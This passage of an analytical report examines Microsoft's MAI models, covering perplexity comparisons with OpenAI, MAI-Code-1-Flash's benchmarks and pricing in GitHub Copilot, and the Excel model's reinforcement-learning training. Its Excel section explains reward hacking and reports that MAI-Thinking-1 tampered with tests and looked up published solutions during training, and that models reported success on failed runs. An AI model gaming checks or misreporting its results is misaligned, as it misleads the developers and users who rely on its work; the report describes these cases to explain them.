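Suleyman's claim about OpenAI at the same staff meeting attracted more attention. He said that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. This comes from 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Suleyman said the comparison was private and drew on technical information that Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. That information let Microsoft measure its models against OpenAI's in ways that other competitors could not, even if it did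 not train on OpenAI's outputs.

A public comparison followed on November 22, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories report a common measure called perplexity. It captures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. With OpenAI's permission, Suleyman published Microsoft's results on OpenAI's own test set, which Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, set beside OpenAI's figures:

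| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's newest models | Below 0.8 |
| OpenAI model behind recent mathematics breakthroughs | About 0.76 |

The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's scheme for dividing text into tokens. MAI-Base-2 scores much better than GPT-4 but worse than OpenAI's newest work. The score improved by 0.059 from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2, and Microsoft would need another improvement of that size to reach 0.76.

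Suleyman's claims also became more modest. In October he told staff that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's base, but in November he said publicly that the two were "in the same ballpark". He may have been referring to different tests. The November statement is safer to rely on because it comes with a score on a test that OpenAI designed.

Neither comparison measures what a customer would notice. A base model only predicts text, and needs post-training before it can reliably follow instructions, use tools or refuse dangerous requests. A base model that predicts text well is a better starting point, but post-training can still turn two equally good base models into very different products.

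### Three to six months behind

In October 2026 Nadella set a goal for the MAI models to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of their training cost. The goal was part of a wider effort to make AI cheaper, which Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026) described that month. Claessens's *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient à avoir* (2026) reported that by late November Nadella was openly content to be six months behind if Microsoft's models cost a fraction as much.

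Building a model is cheaper for a follower because the leader pays for the experiments that fail, while the follower can read about many of those that worked and train on newer chips. The follower's models arrive later, which hardly matters for routine requests but does matter for difficult work, where a new model may succeed at something the previous one could not do at all.

Microsoft's releases so far fit the timetable only under a generous definition of "match":

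| MAI model | Rival | Gap | What Microsoft compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | 3 to 4 months | One coding benchmark |
| MAI-Base-2, October 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol, in Copilot from July 9 | Just over 3 months | Text prediction before post-training |
| MAI Code 2, November 17 | GPT-6.1 Sol, newer than GPT-5.6 | Under 5 months | Average of four coding benchmarks |

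MAI-Thinking-1 caught up with Opus 4.6 in coding on time, but the delay should arguably be measured up to the date when customers could use the model freely. MAI Code 2 reached 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's average score. The comparison covers only coding, and Microsoft had not yet tuned the model for scientific research or very long tasks, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026). Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, also drew attention to a "cliff" on SWE-Atlas, one of the four tests, which an average can hide.

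The cost goal is harder to check. Training MAI-Base-2 took about 14.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $44 million, excluding staff, data, failed experiments and post-training. By Suleyman's ratio, OpenAI's equivalent would have cost about $175 million, but the ratio is based on confidential information.

Even a saving of that size would be small beside Microsoft's quarterly costs. Running costs matter more to Copilot than training costs, because Microsoft pays for training only once. A model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily cheap to run, and MAI-Base-2 uses more than twice as many parameters per token as MAI-Base-1.

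The first proper test of the timetable comes on January 9, 2027, six months after GPT-5.6 arrived in Copilot. To meet the goal for that model, Microsoft would need to release a finished general-purpose model by then, probably one built on MAI-Base-2, that matches GPT-5.6 on ordinary work as well as on coding tests.

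## MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot

MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model for everyday programming, became available in GitHub Copilot on June 2, 2026, the day Microsoft announced it. GitHub offered it first in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor (GitHub, 2026), and about 10% of individual users had access at the start. GitHub extended it to other editors and the command line on June 18 (*MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces*, 2026). Business customers got access on June 26, but only if their administrators switched it on (*MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026).

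### Size

Like MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Code-1-Flash is a mixture of experts, and it uses about 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters for each token. Suleyman gave the smaller figure at Build, where he said the model had "just 5B parameters", while Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) gives the total. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, the model card for a security model that Microsoft built by training MAI-Code-1-Flash further, lists both numbers.

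The 5 billion figure is the better guide to running costs, but not to memory needs. A model with only 5 billion parameters in total would fit on an ordinary laptop. When Microsoft later released a downloadable version of this model's successor, which is almost the same size, it recommended a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, even with each parameter shrunk to three bits.

### Training inside the harness

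Microsoft made MAI-Code-1-Flash by taking a checkpoint of MAI-Thinking-1 from the end of mid-training, before that model had learned to reason, and compressing it to about a seventh of its size. Microsoft doesn't explain how the compression worked in this model card or the next one.

Three stages of training followed. Microsoft first used a modest number of good examples to teach the model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. It then trained the model on about 2 million artificial tasks, moving from simple to complex. The last stage was reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments. Each environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project with a bug and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed.

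During this training the model worked in the same harness that runs GitHub Copilot for customers, which can help a small model a good deal. A harness offers a fixed set of tools, and each tool accepts instructions only in a certain form. For example, an editing tool might replace a passage of code only when the model reproduces the original exactly. If the model gets the indentation wrong, it receives an error and has to try again, perhaps using thousands more tokens. A large model can usually work out an unfamiliar tool from its description and recover from a mistake, but a small one is more likely to repeat it. After practising with the same tool on many thousands of graded tasks, the small model no longer has to work out how to use it during a customer's request.

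Microsoft also trained the model to answer simple questions briefly and use more tokens on hard ones. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) argues that training and testing in the production harness makes gains in testing more likely to carry over to real use. That is reasonable, but the model may do less well with other tools as a result. This hardly mattered in June, when the model was available only in GitHub Copilot.

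### Benchmark scores

At launch, Microsoft compared the model with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, running both in the Copilot harness. The first three tests below use problems from real software projects, and the fourth uses command-line tasks.

| Test | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fewer tokens used by MAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 6% |
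| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 11% |
| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 14% |

Microsoft advertised MAI-Code-1-Flash as solving "harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens". The 60% comes from SWE-Bench Verified, where both models scored highest. On SWE-Bench Pro, the hardest of the four benchmarks for both models, MAI-Code-1-Flash used 6% fewer tokens.

The comparison also became less favorable to MAI-Code-1-Flash over the summer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), published in August, gives the same SWE-Bench Verified figures for MAI-Code-1-Flash, but shows Haiku 4.5 scoring 69.8% and using far fewer tokens than before. MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead shrinks from 5 points to 1.8, or nine problems out of 500, and its token saving from 60% to 48%. Microsoft does not explain the difference, and says in both cards that it tested every model in the same harness with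 the same settings.

The August card adds a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which was missing from the June tables. GPT-5.4 mini scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, slightly below MAI-Code-1-Flash, but used fewer tokens. On a newer version of the command-line test, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.7% and MAI-Code-1-Flash 51.7%. So MAI-Code-1-Flash was competitive with the other small models but not consistently better than them.

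The results call for caution for two further reasons. Microsoft's model was already familiar with the harness and its rivals presumably were not, so the results are more useful to a Copilot customer than to anyone comparing the models in general. Microsoft also lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the model's post-training data. These are probably problems built in the same way as the benchmark's, rather than the test questions themselves, but the model had still been trained on similar problems.

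Microsoft was more open about one weakness. It wrote 186 trick questions, including famous puzzles with a detail reversed, to test whether the model reasoned or repeated a remembered answer. The model scored 85.8% overall but less than 50% on questions where a familiar method is tempting but wrong. A programmer might meet the same problem in code that looks like a common pattern but differs from it in one important place.

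### The price in credits

GitHub charges for model use in AI credits, worth one cent each, once a customer has used up their plan's allowance. An early version of GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed MAI-Code-1-Flash at 75 credits per million input tokens and 450 per million output tokens. The last column below shows the cost of a request with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, ignoring the discount for text the model has already processed.

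| Model | Credits per million tokens in | Credits per million tokens out | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 200 | 2.25 credits |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 75 | 450 | 6 credits |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75 | 450 | 6 credits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 500 | 7.5 credits |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 500 | 2,500 | 37.5 credits |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 3,000 | 40 credits |

Microsoft therefore matched GPT-5.4 mini's price and undercut Haiku 4.5 by a fifth in this example. The large saving came from using any small model instead of a frontier one. These are the prices customers pay, but Microsoft's own cost of running the model could be much lower.

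### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

At Build, Suleyman claimed that MAI-Thinking-1 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 in coding. He did not make that claim about MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model that he introduced a few sentences later and compared with Haiku, according to Microsoft AI's transcript of the keynote.

The two claims are easy to confuse because the SWE-Bench Pro scores are so close, at 52.8% for MAI-Thinking-1 and 51.2% for MAI-Code-1-Flash. The scores are weak evidence that MAI-Code-1-Flash is nearly as good as Opus 4.6, because they come from a single benchmark and different test setups, and Microsoft did not include any Opus model in MAI-Code-1-Flash's model card. Suleyman compared Opus with MAI-Thinking-1, which was not on GitHub's price list, so Copilot customers could not pick it from the menu.

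### What developers did with it

On July 23 Microsoft published figures comparing MAI-Code-1-Flash with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in real use. The figures are more interesting than benchmark scores because developers were doing their own work, but Microsoft AI did not precisely define any of the three measures it used.

The code acceptance rate is normally the share of a model's proposed code that developers choose to keep. In VS Code, it was about 10% higher for MAI-Code-1-Flash than for either rival. The 10% is probably a relative difference, such as a rise from 30% to 33%, because Microsoft later described an increase from 51.7% to 62.9% on a benchmark as a 22% improvement. Acceptance is also only a first judgment, because a developer may later find that the code doesn't work and delete it.

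The second measure was whether developers came back to the model on several days. They were 6% more likely to do so with MAI-Code-1-Flash than with GPT-5.4 mini, and 11% more likely than with Haiku 4.5. Some may have come back because they liked the model, but Copilot's automatic model selection could also send their requests to it, so others may have used it again without choosing it or noticing.

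Median token use, the third measure, was 10% lower than for the two rivals. A median reflects the typical case and is little affected by the few very long tasks that can dominate a bill. Microsoft also reported "more user-initiated turns", meaning that developers sent the model more messages. If the token figure is per message, total use could have risen. For example, three messages at 10,000 tokens each use 30,000 tokens, while four at 9,000 use 36,000. Developers may have sent more messages because they enjoyed working with the model, or because they had to correct it more often.

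Microsoft did not publish the number of developers in each comparison, the dates covered or the underlying rates. The missing sample sizes probably matter least. Millions of people had used the model, and if the groups using the other two models were also large, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 10% difference.

A bigger problem is that Microsoft did not say it had assigned developers or requests to the three models at random, so the models may have received different work. Suppose developers accept 60% of small edits and 30% of large changes, whichever model produces them. A model whose work is 70% small edits would have an acceptance rate of 51%, and one whose work is 55% small edits would have a rate of 46.5%. The first rate is about 10% higher, although the models are equally good. Automatic selection could easily produce a gap like this if it sent simpler requests to the new model.

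Individual users had the model for up to seven weeks before July 23, but businesses had it for less than four weeks, and only if an administrator had enabled it. The results may therefore come mostly from students, hobbyists and independent programmers, who do different work from a bank's software team.

Microsoft could settle most of this by sending a random share of suitable requests to each model and publishing the results. Until then, the July figures are decent evidence that developers found MAI-Code-1-Flash an acceptable substitute for other small models, but weak evidence that it was better. They provide no evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models, which developers could still select from the same menu for difficult problems.

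Some developers had little interest in small models. Within hours of the launch, a user called bel8 wrote in EvanZhouDev's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News that "for serious coding they tend to waste your expensive time". The comment was about models like Haiku 4.5 and wasn't based on trying Microsoft's. The same user had cancelled GitHub Copilot the day before over its new billing. In GitHub's own feedback thread, *MAI-Code-1-Flash is now available for GitHub Copilot*, several people were still trying to get the model. One asked why individual accounts had received it before businesses that paid for a premium product.

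### The successors

Microsoft replaced the model after ten weeks. On August 11 GitHub (2026) introduced MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which can also read images, at a 73% lower price. The example request that had cost 6 credits now cost 1.6 credits. Microsoft planned to retire the original model on September 10, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP (2026).

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the new version used 25% fewer tokens per task in GitHub Copilot. In benchmark tests, token use fell by about 20% on SWE-Bench Verified but rose by about 20% on the command-line test, where the model also solved many more problems. Microsoft also reported that "code survival" had risen by 4%, but did not define the term, which usually means the share of accepted code that is still in place some time later. This is a better measure than acceptance because it accounts for code that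 developers accept and later remove or rewrite, but Microsoft compared the new version only with its predecessor.

Nadella told investors on October 28 that the model had 3 million users in GitHub Copilot "last month alone". The *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* calls it "MAI-CodeFlash", without a version number. If he meant September, most of those users probably had version 1.1. Three million is 6% of the 50 million GitHub Copilot users Microsoft reported in July, though that figure may include people who no longer use the product regularly. Customers on the free and student plans could get version 1.1 only through automatic selection, so an unknown number of the 3 million never chose it.

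By November the model had lost its price advantage. A later version of GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 10 credits per million input tokens and 50 per million output tokens, compared with 20 and 120 for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The example request would cost 0.75 credits with either rival, less than half Microsoft's price.

Microsoft responded on November 17 with two new models. GitHub (2026) recommends MAI Code 2 Flash for routine work and the larger MAI Code 2 for complex tasks such as deep debugging and changes across many files. GitHub also reversed the default for businesses, which now get new models automatically unless an administrator has turned that setting off. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, described the strategy as a bet that software teams need affordable models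 for particular tasks more than frontier performance for every job.

With MAI Code 2, Microsoft finally compared a coding model in GitHub Copilot with frontier models. Aleinikov set out the individual scores behind Microsoft's average:

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
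| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The averages are close, but a team would notice a gap of 14.4 points if its work resembled SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex tasks across a whole code repository. On the same day, GitHub also added GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer version of the OpenAI model in Microsoft's comparison.

The advertised savings depend partly on a temporary discount. Microsoft put the average cost of a task at $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5, according to *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026). Aleinikov noted that the MAI Code 2 figure uses a half-price offer that ends on May 17, 2027. At full price, the task would cost about $0.62, which is a tenth of the cost with Opus 5.5 and 81% of the cost with GPT-6.1 Sol, up from the advertised 40%. MAI Code 2 Flash is also half price, at $0.052 a task, or 65% of the cost with GPT-6 Luna. If its price doubles too,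 it will cost about 30% more than Luna.

On November 19, Aleinikov found that Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, did not yet list MAI Code 2.

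## The MAI model in Excel

Microsoft made its Excel model by further training MAI-Code-1-Flash, the small coding model from GitHub Copilot, on spreadsheet work. It then tried the new model on real requests and concluded from users' feedback that the model was as good as GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. Microsoft has published more about this model than about any other MAI text model in its office programs. Outside research supports the training method, but only Microsoft has the evidence for its claim about quality.

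### From coding model to spreadsheet model

Microsoft started from a checkpoint, a saved state of a model that can be trained further. It consists mainly of the model's weights, also called parameters. This checkpoint could already follow instructions, write code and use tools. In its July 23 post, Microsoft AI described Excel as a test of whether those abilities would transfer from programming to office work.

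The new training used a reinforcement learning environment built around Excel instead of software projects. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* compares these environments to training gyms. An Excel environment needs practice workbooks, instructions like those users type, a set of Excel tools and a grader to score the finished work. The July post doesn't say where the practice workbooks came from.

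The post includes a flowchart of "The Excel climb", with four steps called action, review, execute and update. Microsoft doesn't define them, but this is the most natural reading:

1. Action: the model proposes an operation, such as writing a formula in a column.
2. Review: the software checks the proposal before anything changes.
3. Execute: Excel carries out the operation.
4. Update: the workbook changes, and the model receives the new contents.

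The model can go round this loop several times before it finishes. The grader then scores the output, and the training software adjusts the weights. ("Update" could also refer to the weights, but the flowchart shows those separately.)

Microsoft has not published the Excel grader, the number of tasks or the length of the training. Its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 is the best guide, because it documents the same general method. To train that model, Microsoft AI gave every multi-step task a fresh, isolated computing environment and destroyed it afterwards, so one attempt couldn't affect another. The graders combined software tests, comparisons of the final state with the expected one, and judgments by other AI models. Some of the tasks resembled office work, such as managing inventory and creating reports.

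### An invented task, attempted four times

Suppose a practice workbook lists 40 employees, with their hours for the week in column B and hourly rates in column C. The instruction is to add each person's pay, with time and a half for hours above 40. This example and its grading rules are illustrative, not a task published by Microsoft.

In one attempt, the model first proposes to write the pay in column D. The review step finds that column D already contains notes, so the software rejects the proposal. The model then chooses column E and this formula:

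=MIN(B2,40)*C2+MAX(B2-40,0)*C2*1.5

Excel fills the column and returns the new values. They look right, so the model finishes.

A simple grader could compare the 40 pay figures with a correct copy and give 1 point if they all match, or 0 if any differ. Training software usually has the model attempt a task many times, because the attempts vary. Here are four:

| Attempt | What the model does | Pay for 45 hours at $20 | Simple grader | Stricter grader |
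|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiplies hours by rate and ignores overtime | $900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Types in the correct amounts as plain numbers | $950 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Uses the formula above | $950 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Uses the same formula but stops ten rows early | $950 | 0 | 0 |

The simple grader can't distinguish B from C. But if someone later corrects an employee's hours, the pay changes in C and stays wrong in B. The stricter grader tests for this by changing one employee's hours after the model has finished and checking that the pay changes too.

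The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The MAI-Thinking-1 report uses this formula:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

With the stricter grader, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so attempt C gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in C slightly more likely and those in A, B and D slightly less likely. It limits the size of each change because one lucky attempt is weak evidence. Every token in C gets the same credit, including those in the mistaken proposal to use column D, so the software needs many attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

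With the simple grader, B and C would both get +1, so the model would learn that typing in numbers is as good as writing a formula. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Microsoft AI found other cases when it trained MAI-Thinking-1 to code. The model sometimes searched the internet or a project's history for the published solution, or tampered with the tests. In response, Microsoft restricted internet access, removed later project history and hid the tests until grading.

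Microsoft calls the whole process hill-climbing, because repeated small changes move the model towards higher scores.

MAI-Thinking-1's training filtered problems by difficulty, which matters for Excel if Microsoft used the same method there. The training compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same score. Microsoft therefore had the model try each problem up to 128 times and kept only the problems it solved between 10% and 80% of the time. This saves computing, but a small model gets little practice at tasks it almost never completes.

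The second is a penalty for long answers, which is larger on problems the model usually solves. At Microsoft's main setting, an answer that used half the permitted length would lose about 0.09 points on a problem with a 75% success rate and 0.025 points on one with a 20% rate. This teaches the model to be brief on routine work, where most of the savings are.

### Why coding skill might carry over

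A spreadsheet formula is a small program that takes inputs from other cells, applies rules and returns a result. An error in one cell can spread to every cell that depends on it. Software can also control Excel through code. A model that has learned to run a program, read the error message and try again can do much the same in a workbook.

Tests of other companies' products support the idea. In *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of finance tasks in spreadsheets, tools made for programmers got the best scores at two levels of difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 92.4 out of 100 at level 2, and OpenAI's Codex scored 72.6 at the harder level 4. Anthropic's and OpenAI's Excel assistants produced worse spreadsheets than the web version of Claude. MAI-Code-1-Flash also had some skill with tools outside programming before its Excel training. According to its model card, it scored 71.7% on a test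 of tool use in telecoms, compared with 54.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Working in Excel takes more than knowing how to code, however. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh et al., 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on WTM-Bench, 150 tasks in which a model must restore formulas, charts and other features removed from real Excel workbooks. In a sample of 1,858 failed runs, the models left out the feature or gave it the wrong shape in 62%, put it in the wrong place in 26%, and got only the values wrong in 12%. The main difficulty was working out what belonged where in somebody else's workbook, a skill that practice in Excel could teach.

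Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, provide the closest public equivalent to Microsoft's training. They took Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it inside real copies of Excel. Their 5,928 practice tasks came from questions on an Excel forum. The reward was much like the simple grader above, with credit only if every specified cell matched. They tested the model at each stage on SpreadsheetBench, a public set of 912 tasks:

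| Stage | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0% |
| With a harness designed for spreadsheets | 15.6% |
| With more spreadsheet tools | 19.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 4.1 points and cut the average number of rounds per task from about 20 to 11. The better harness and tools added 7.3 points. Microsoft controls both the harness and the model in Excel, so it can improve both.

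The gains varied a lot by subject. On a separate set of professional tasks, the success rate rose from 15.6% to 29.3% in beginner finance but stayed at 1.1% in real estate. The model had very few successes in real estate to build on, although other subjects with similar starting rates improved by a few percentage points.

Chi and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can improve a small model's spreadsheet work, but their model failed three-quarters of the main test. Microsoft had a stronger starting model and far more computing power, so it may have achieved much more. Neither group has isolated the benefit of learning to code first. Microsoft could measure that benefit by giving the same Excel training to a similar model that skipped the coding stage and comparing the two.

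### How to read the training graph

A graph of the model's progress in Microsoft's July post is hard to interpret because the post and the graph's text description differ on what it shows. Microsoft says in the post that it shows the model improving on Excel tests. According to the text description, it shows pass rates on "SWE Bench", a coding benchmark, across several checkpoints labelled "Code" and "Excel". The rates start below 72% and peak at 86%.

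The starting point fits the 71.6% that MAI-Code-1-Flash scored on SWE-Bench Verified. If the whole graph showed that benchmark, Excel training would have raised the model's coding score by about 14 points. This is very unlikely, because the improved coding model that followed in August scored only 72.6%, according to Microsoft AI.

More probably, the "Excel" points show results on a spreadsheet test and the "Code" points show results on a coding test. In that case, the rise from 72% to 86% is not an improvement, because the two figures measure different things. The progress between Excel checkpoints could still be real, but Microsoft doesn't name the Excel test or describe its difficulty. The description also mentions no score for GPT-5.6, so the graph can't support the claim that the two models are equally good.

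### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

Microsoft made its first claim about Excel at Build on June 2. Suleyman said in the keynote that an MAI model tuned for Excel was "comparable to GPT 5.4 on public and private benchmarks" and up to ten times as efficient. He didn't name the benchmarks. *Building a hill-climbing machine*, published the same day, went slightly further and said the model "matches" GPT-5.4.

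The efficiency figure was a forecast of output tokens per dollar. Microsoft AI explains in a footnote to the keynote transcript that it used OpenAI's public prices and an estimate for the MAI model based on its size. A customer's request can cost more or less than the figure suggests, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. If the MAI model's tokens cost a tenth as much as an OpenAI model's but it needed twice as many, the request would cost a fifth as much. The figure also leaves out input tokens, which can make up most of a spreadsheet request.

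On July 23, Microsoft AI said the quality of the model in Excel was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks". This time the evidence was "user feedback from production traffic", meaning the reactions of people using the model in the live product. Nadella, speaking to investors on July 29, and Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, both repeated the claim with the word "comparable" but added no new evidence.

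The July claim involves a newer rival, which suggests progress, but it is also narrower. In June, Microsoft cited benchmarks and didn't limit its claim to particular kinds of task, while in July it cited feedback on only the most common tasks. The two claims may also concern different models, since Microsoft didn't say in June which MAI model it had tuned.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 must also have been quick. GPT-5.6 reached Excel only on July 9, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), so Microsoft had at most two weeks of feedback on it from ordinary customers.

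It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.6 Microsoft meant. The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists three: Sol, the most capable, at $30 per million output tokens, Terra at $15 and Luna at $6. Office Watch's *GPT 5.6 Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot* found that the menu in Excel offered only "GPT-5.6", without specifying the version. For a model that uses 5 billion parameters per token, matching Sol would be much more impressive than matching Luna, OpenAI's fast and cheap option.

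GPT-5.6 is no longer the newest model in Copilot either. Microsoft added GPT-6 Astra on September 4, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Microsoft's MAI Work Flash is newer too. The July result is therefore weak evidence of how the latest models compare.

### What "the most common tasks" leaves out

Small models can come close to large ones on one kind of spreadsheet task and fall far behind on another. Uniyal and colleagues gave partial credit for each task, and these were the average scores out of 100 when the models controlled Excel through its built-in programming language:

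| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 52 | 61 | 51 | 57 |
| Formulas | 32 | 62 | 43 | 65 |
| Conditional formatting | 2 | 26 | 18 | 36 |
| Pivot tables | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

(Conditional formatting changes a cell's appearance according to its value. A pivot table groups and totals data.)

The small models were nearly as good as the large ones at charts, even without special training, but much worse at formulas. So if Microsoft's small model does match GPT-5.6 on everyday formulas, its Excel training has helped substantially. But Microsoft hasn't listed the tasks it counts as common, and the claim would mean less if most of them were charts and simple formatting.

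Rare tasks hardly affect an average score. In the collection from which Uniyal and colleagues drew their benchmark, formulas made up 67.5% of the tasks and pivot tables 0.8%, so a model that failed every pivot table task would lose less than one percentage point overall. Long tasks also have little effect on the average, because most tasks in the collection needed only one or two changes to the workbook. The models' scores fell sharply on tasks that needed five or more changes, and the researchers point out that automation would be most valuable on these longer tasks.

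The effect on a particular user can be large. Suppose two models both succeed on 90% of common tasks, but on rare, difficult ones the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 20%. If difficult tasks are 5% of all tasks, the models' overall success rates are 88.5% and 86.5%, so they look nearly equal. For a financial analyst who has difficult tasks half the time, the rates are 75% and 55%.

The model may also be weak in languages other than English. The Microsoft AI model card for MAI-Code-1-Flash lists English as its only supported language, and Microsoft hasn't said whether the Excel training added others.

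### Errors that users don't notice

User feedback is a good measure of whether people like an answer, but not of whether a spreadsheet is correct. In the invented payroll task, attempt A calculates $900 instead of $950 for the employee who worked 45 hours. The column is complete and the amounts look reasonable. Everyone who worked 40 hours or less gets the right pay, so a manager who checks two or three rows could easily approve it.

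*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test built from real business data, shows that nearly correct workbooks often still contain errors. In its financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, filled in about 90% of the required cells correctly on average, but got the entire workbook right only 34% of the time. Many of the workbooks with errors would have looked finished. When asked to find and correct errors, the model completely repaired only 12% of workbooks.

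Users can't rely on a model to report its own failures. Uniyal and colleagues found that when a run had failed almost completely, Claude models still reported success 81% of the time, and GPT models 43%. A user who trusts the model's closing message may give a positive rating before discovering the problem.

This can make a worse model look almost as good as a better one. If one model makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks and another in 10%, but users notice only a fifth of the mistakes, they will see problems in 1% and 2% of tasks. Satisfaction then differs by only one percentage point, even though the second model is wrong twice as often. A smaller model may also answer faster, and some users may rate it more highly for this real benefit, even though speed doesn't make the formulas correct.

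### When one model gets the easier work

As with the GitHub Copilot figures, the router may have given the small model simpler work. This can even reverse the ranking. Here is an invented case in which the MAI model is worse at both easy and hard requests but gets a slightly higher overall rating:

| | Satisfied, easy requests | Satisfied, hard requests | Share of requests that are easy | Satisfied overall |
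|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 90% | 60% | 75% | 82.5% |
| MAI model | 85% | 40% | 95% | 82.8% |

Collecting more feedback wouldn't correct this, because the difference comes from the selection of requests rather than from chance.

Microsoft may have reduced the problem by comparing the models on the same types of task, as the phrase "for the most common tasks" suggests. But one type can include very different requests. Adding up a column and calculating overtime across several sheets both count as writing a formula. A router that sent the first to the MAI model and the second to GPT-5.6 would still give the MAI model an advantage.

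The people who leave feedback may not be typical, since someone who gives up and does the work by hand may not rate the answer. Microsoft didn't say whether "user feedback" meant only ratings or also signs such as whether people kept the changes or repeated their request.

None of this shows that the MAI model is worse than GPT-5.6. A small model may easily handle routine spreadsheet work, and using a cheaper one for it is sensible if harder requests go to other models. In that case, Microsoft's result would show that the combination of models works well, not that the MAI model matches GPT-5.6.

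### A test that would settle it

The remedy is a randomised trial, as it is for GitHub Copilot. In Excel, Microsoft would randomly assign each request to the MAI model or to a named version of GPT-5.6 before it reached the router. Specialists who didn't know which model had produced each workbook would check the formulas, the results and any changes outside the requested area.

The trial would need only about 5,000 requests per model to detect a difference of two percentage points, by a standard calculation that assumes about 85% of requests succeed. Bloomberg reported that in early July, Microsoft's MAI models were already handling tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook. Checking the results would take the most work, although software could do some of it.

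Microsoft would also need to add difficult tasks, because a random sample would contain too few of them. Uniyal and colleagues did this when they built WTM-Bench, raising the share of pivot tables from 0.8% to 15.3%. If Microsoft then published the results separately for each type of task, customers could see which types the small model handled well enough.

Public benchmarks offer a quicker but less complete check. SpreadsheetBench 2 and WTM-Bench tested no MAI models, and Microsoft's model cards for MAI-Code-1-Flash and its August successor list no spreadsheet benchmarks. The omission from WTM-Bench is notable because Microsoft employees created the benchmark and published it in August, after the company had made both of its Excel claims. WTM-Bench did include GPT-5.4, the rival Microsoft named in June, so running the Excel model on the same 150 tasks would at least test the June claim.

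Even a high score on such a benchmark wouldn't show that a model can do the hardest work. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents on building complete financial workbooks from scratch, including one that would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The best agent met the standard for accuracy and quality on only 16% of the tasks. Frontier models are still unreliable at this kind of work, so the output of a model that matches one of them in Excel would still need checking.

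## Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat

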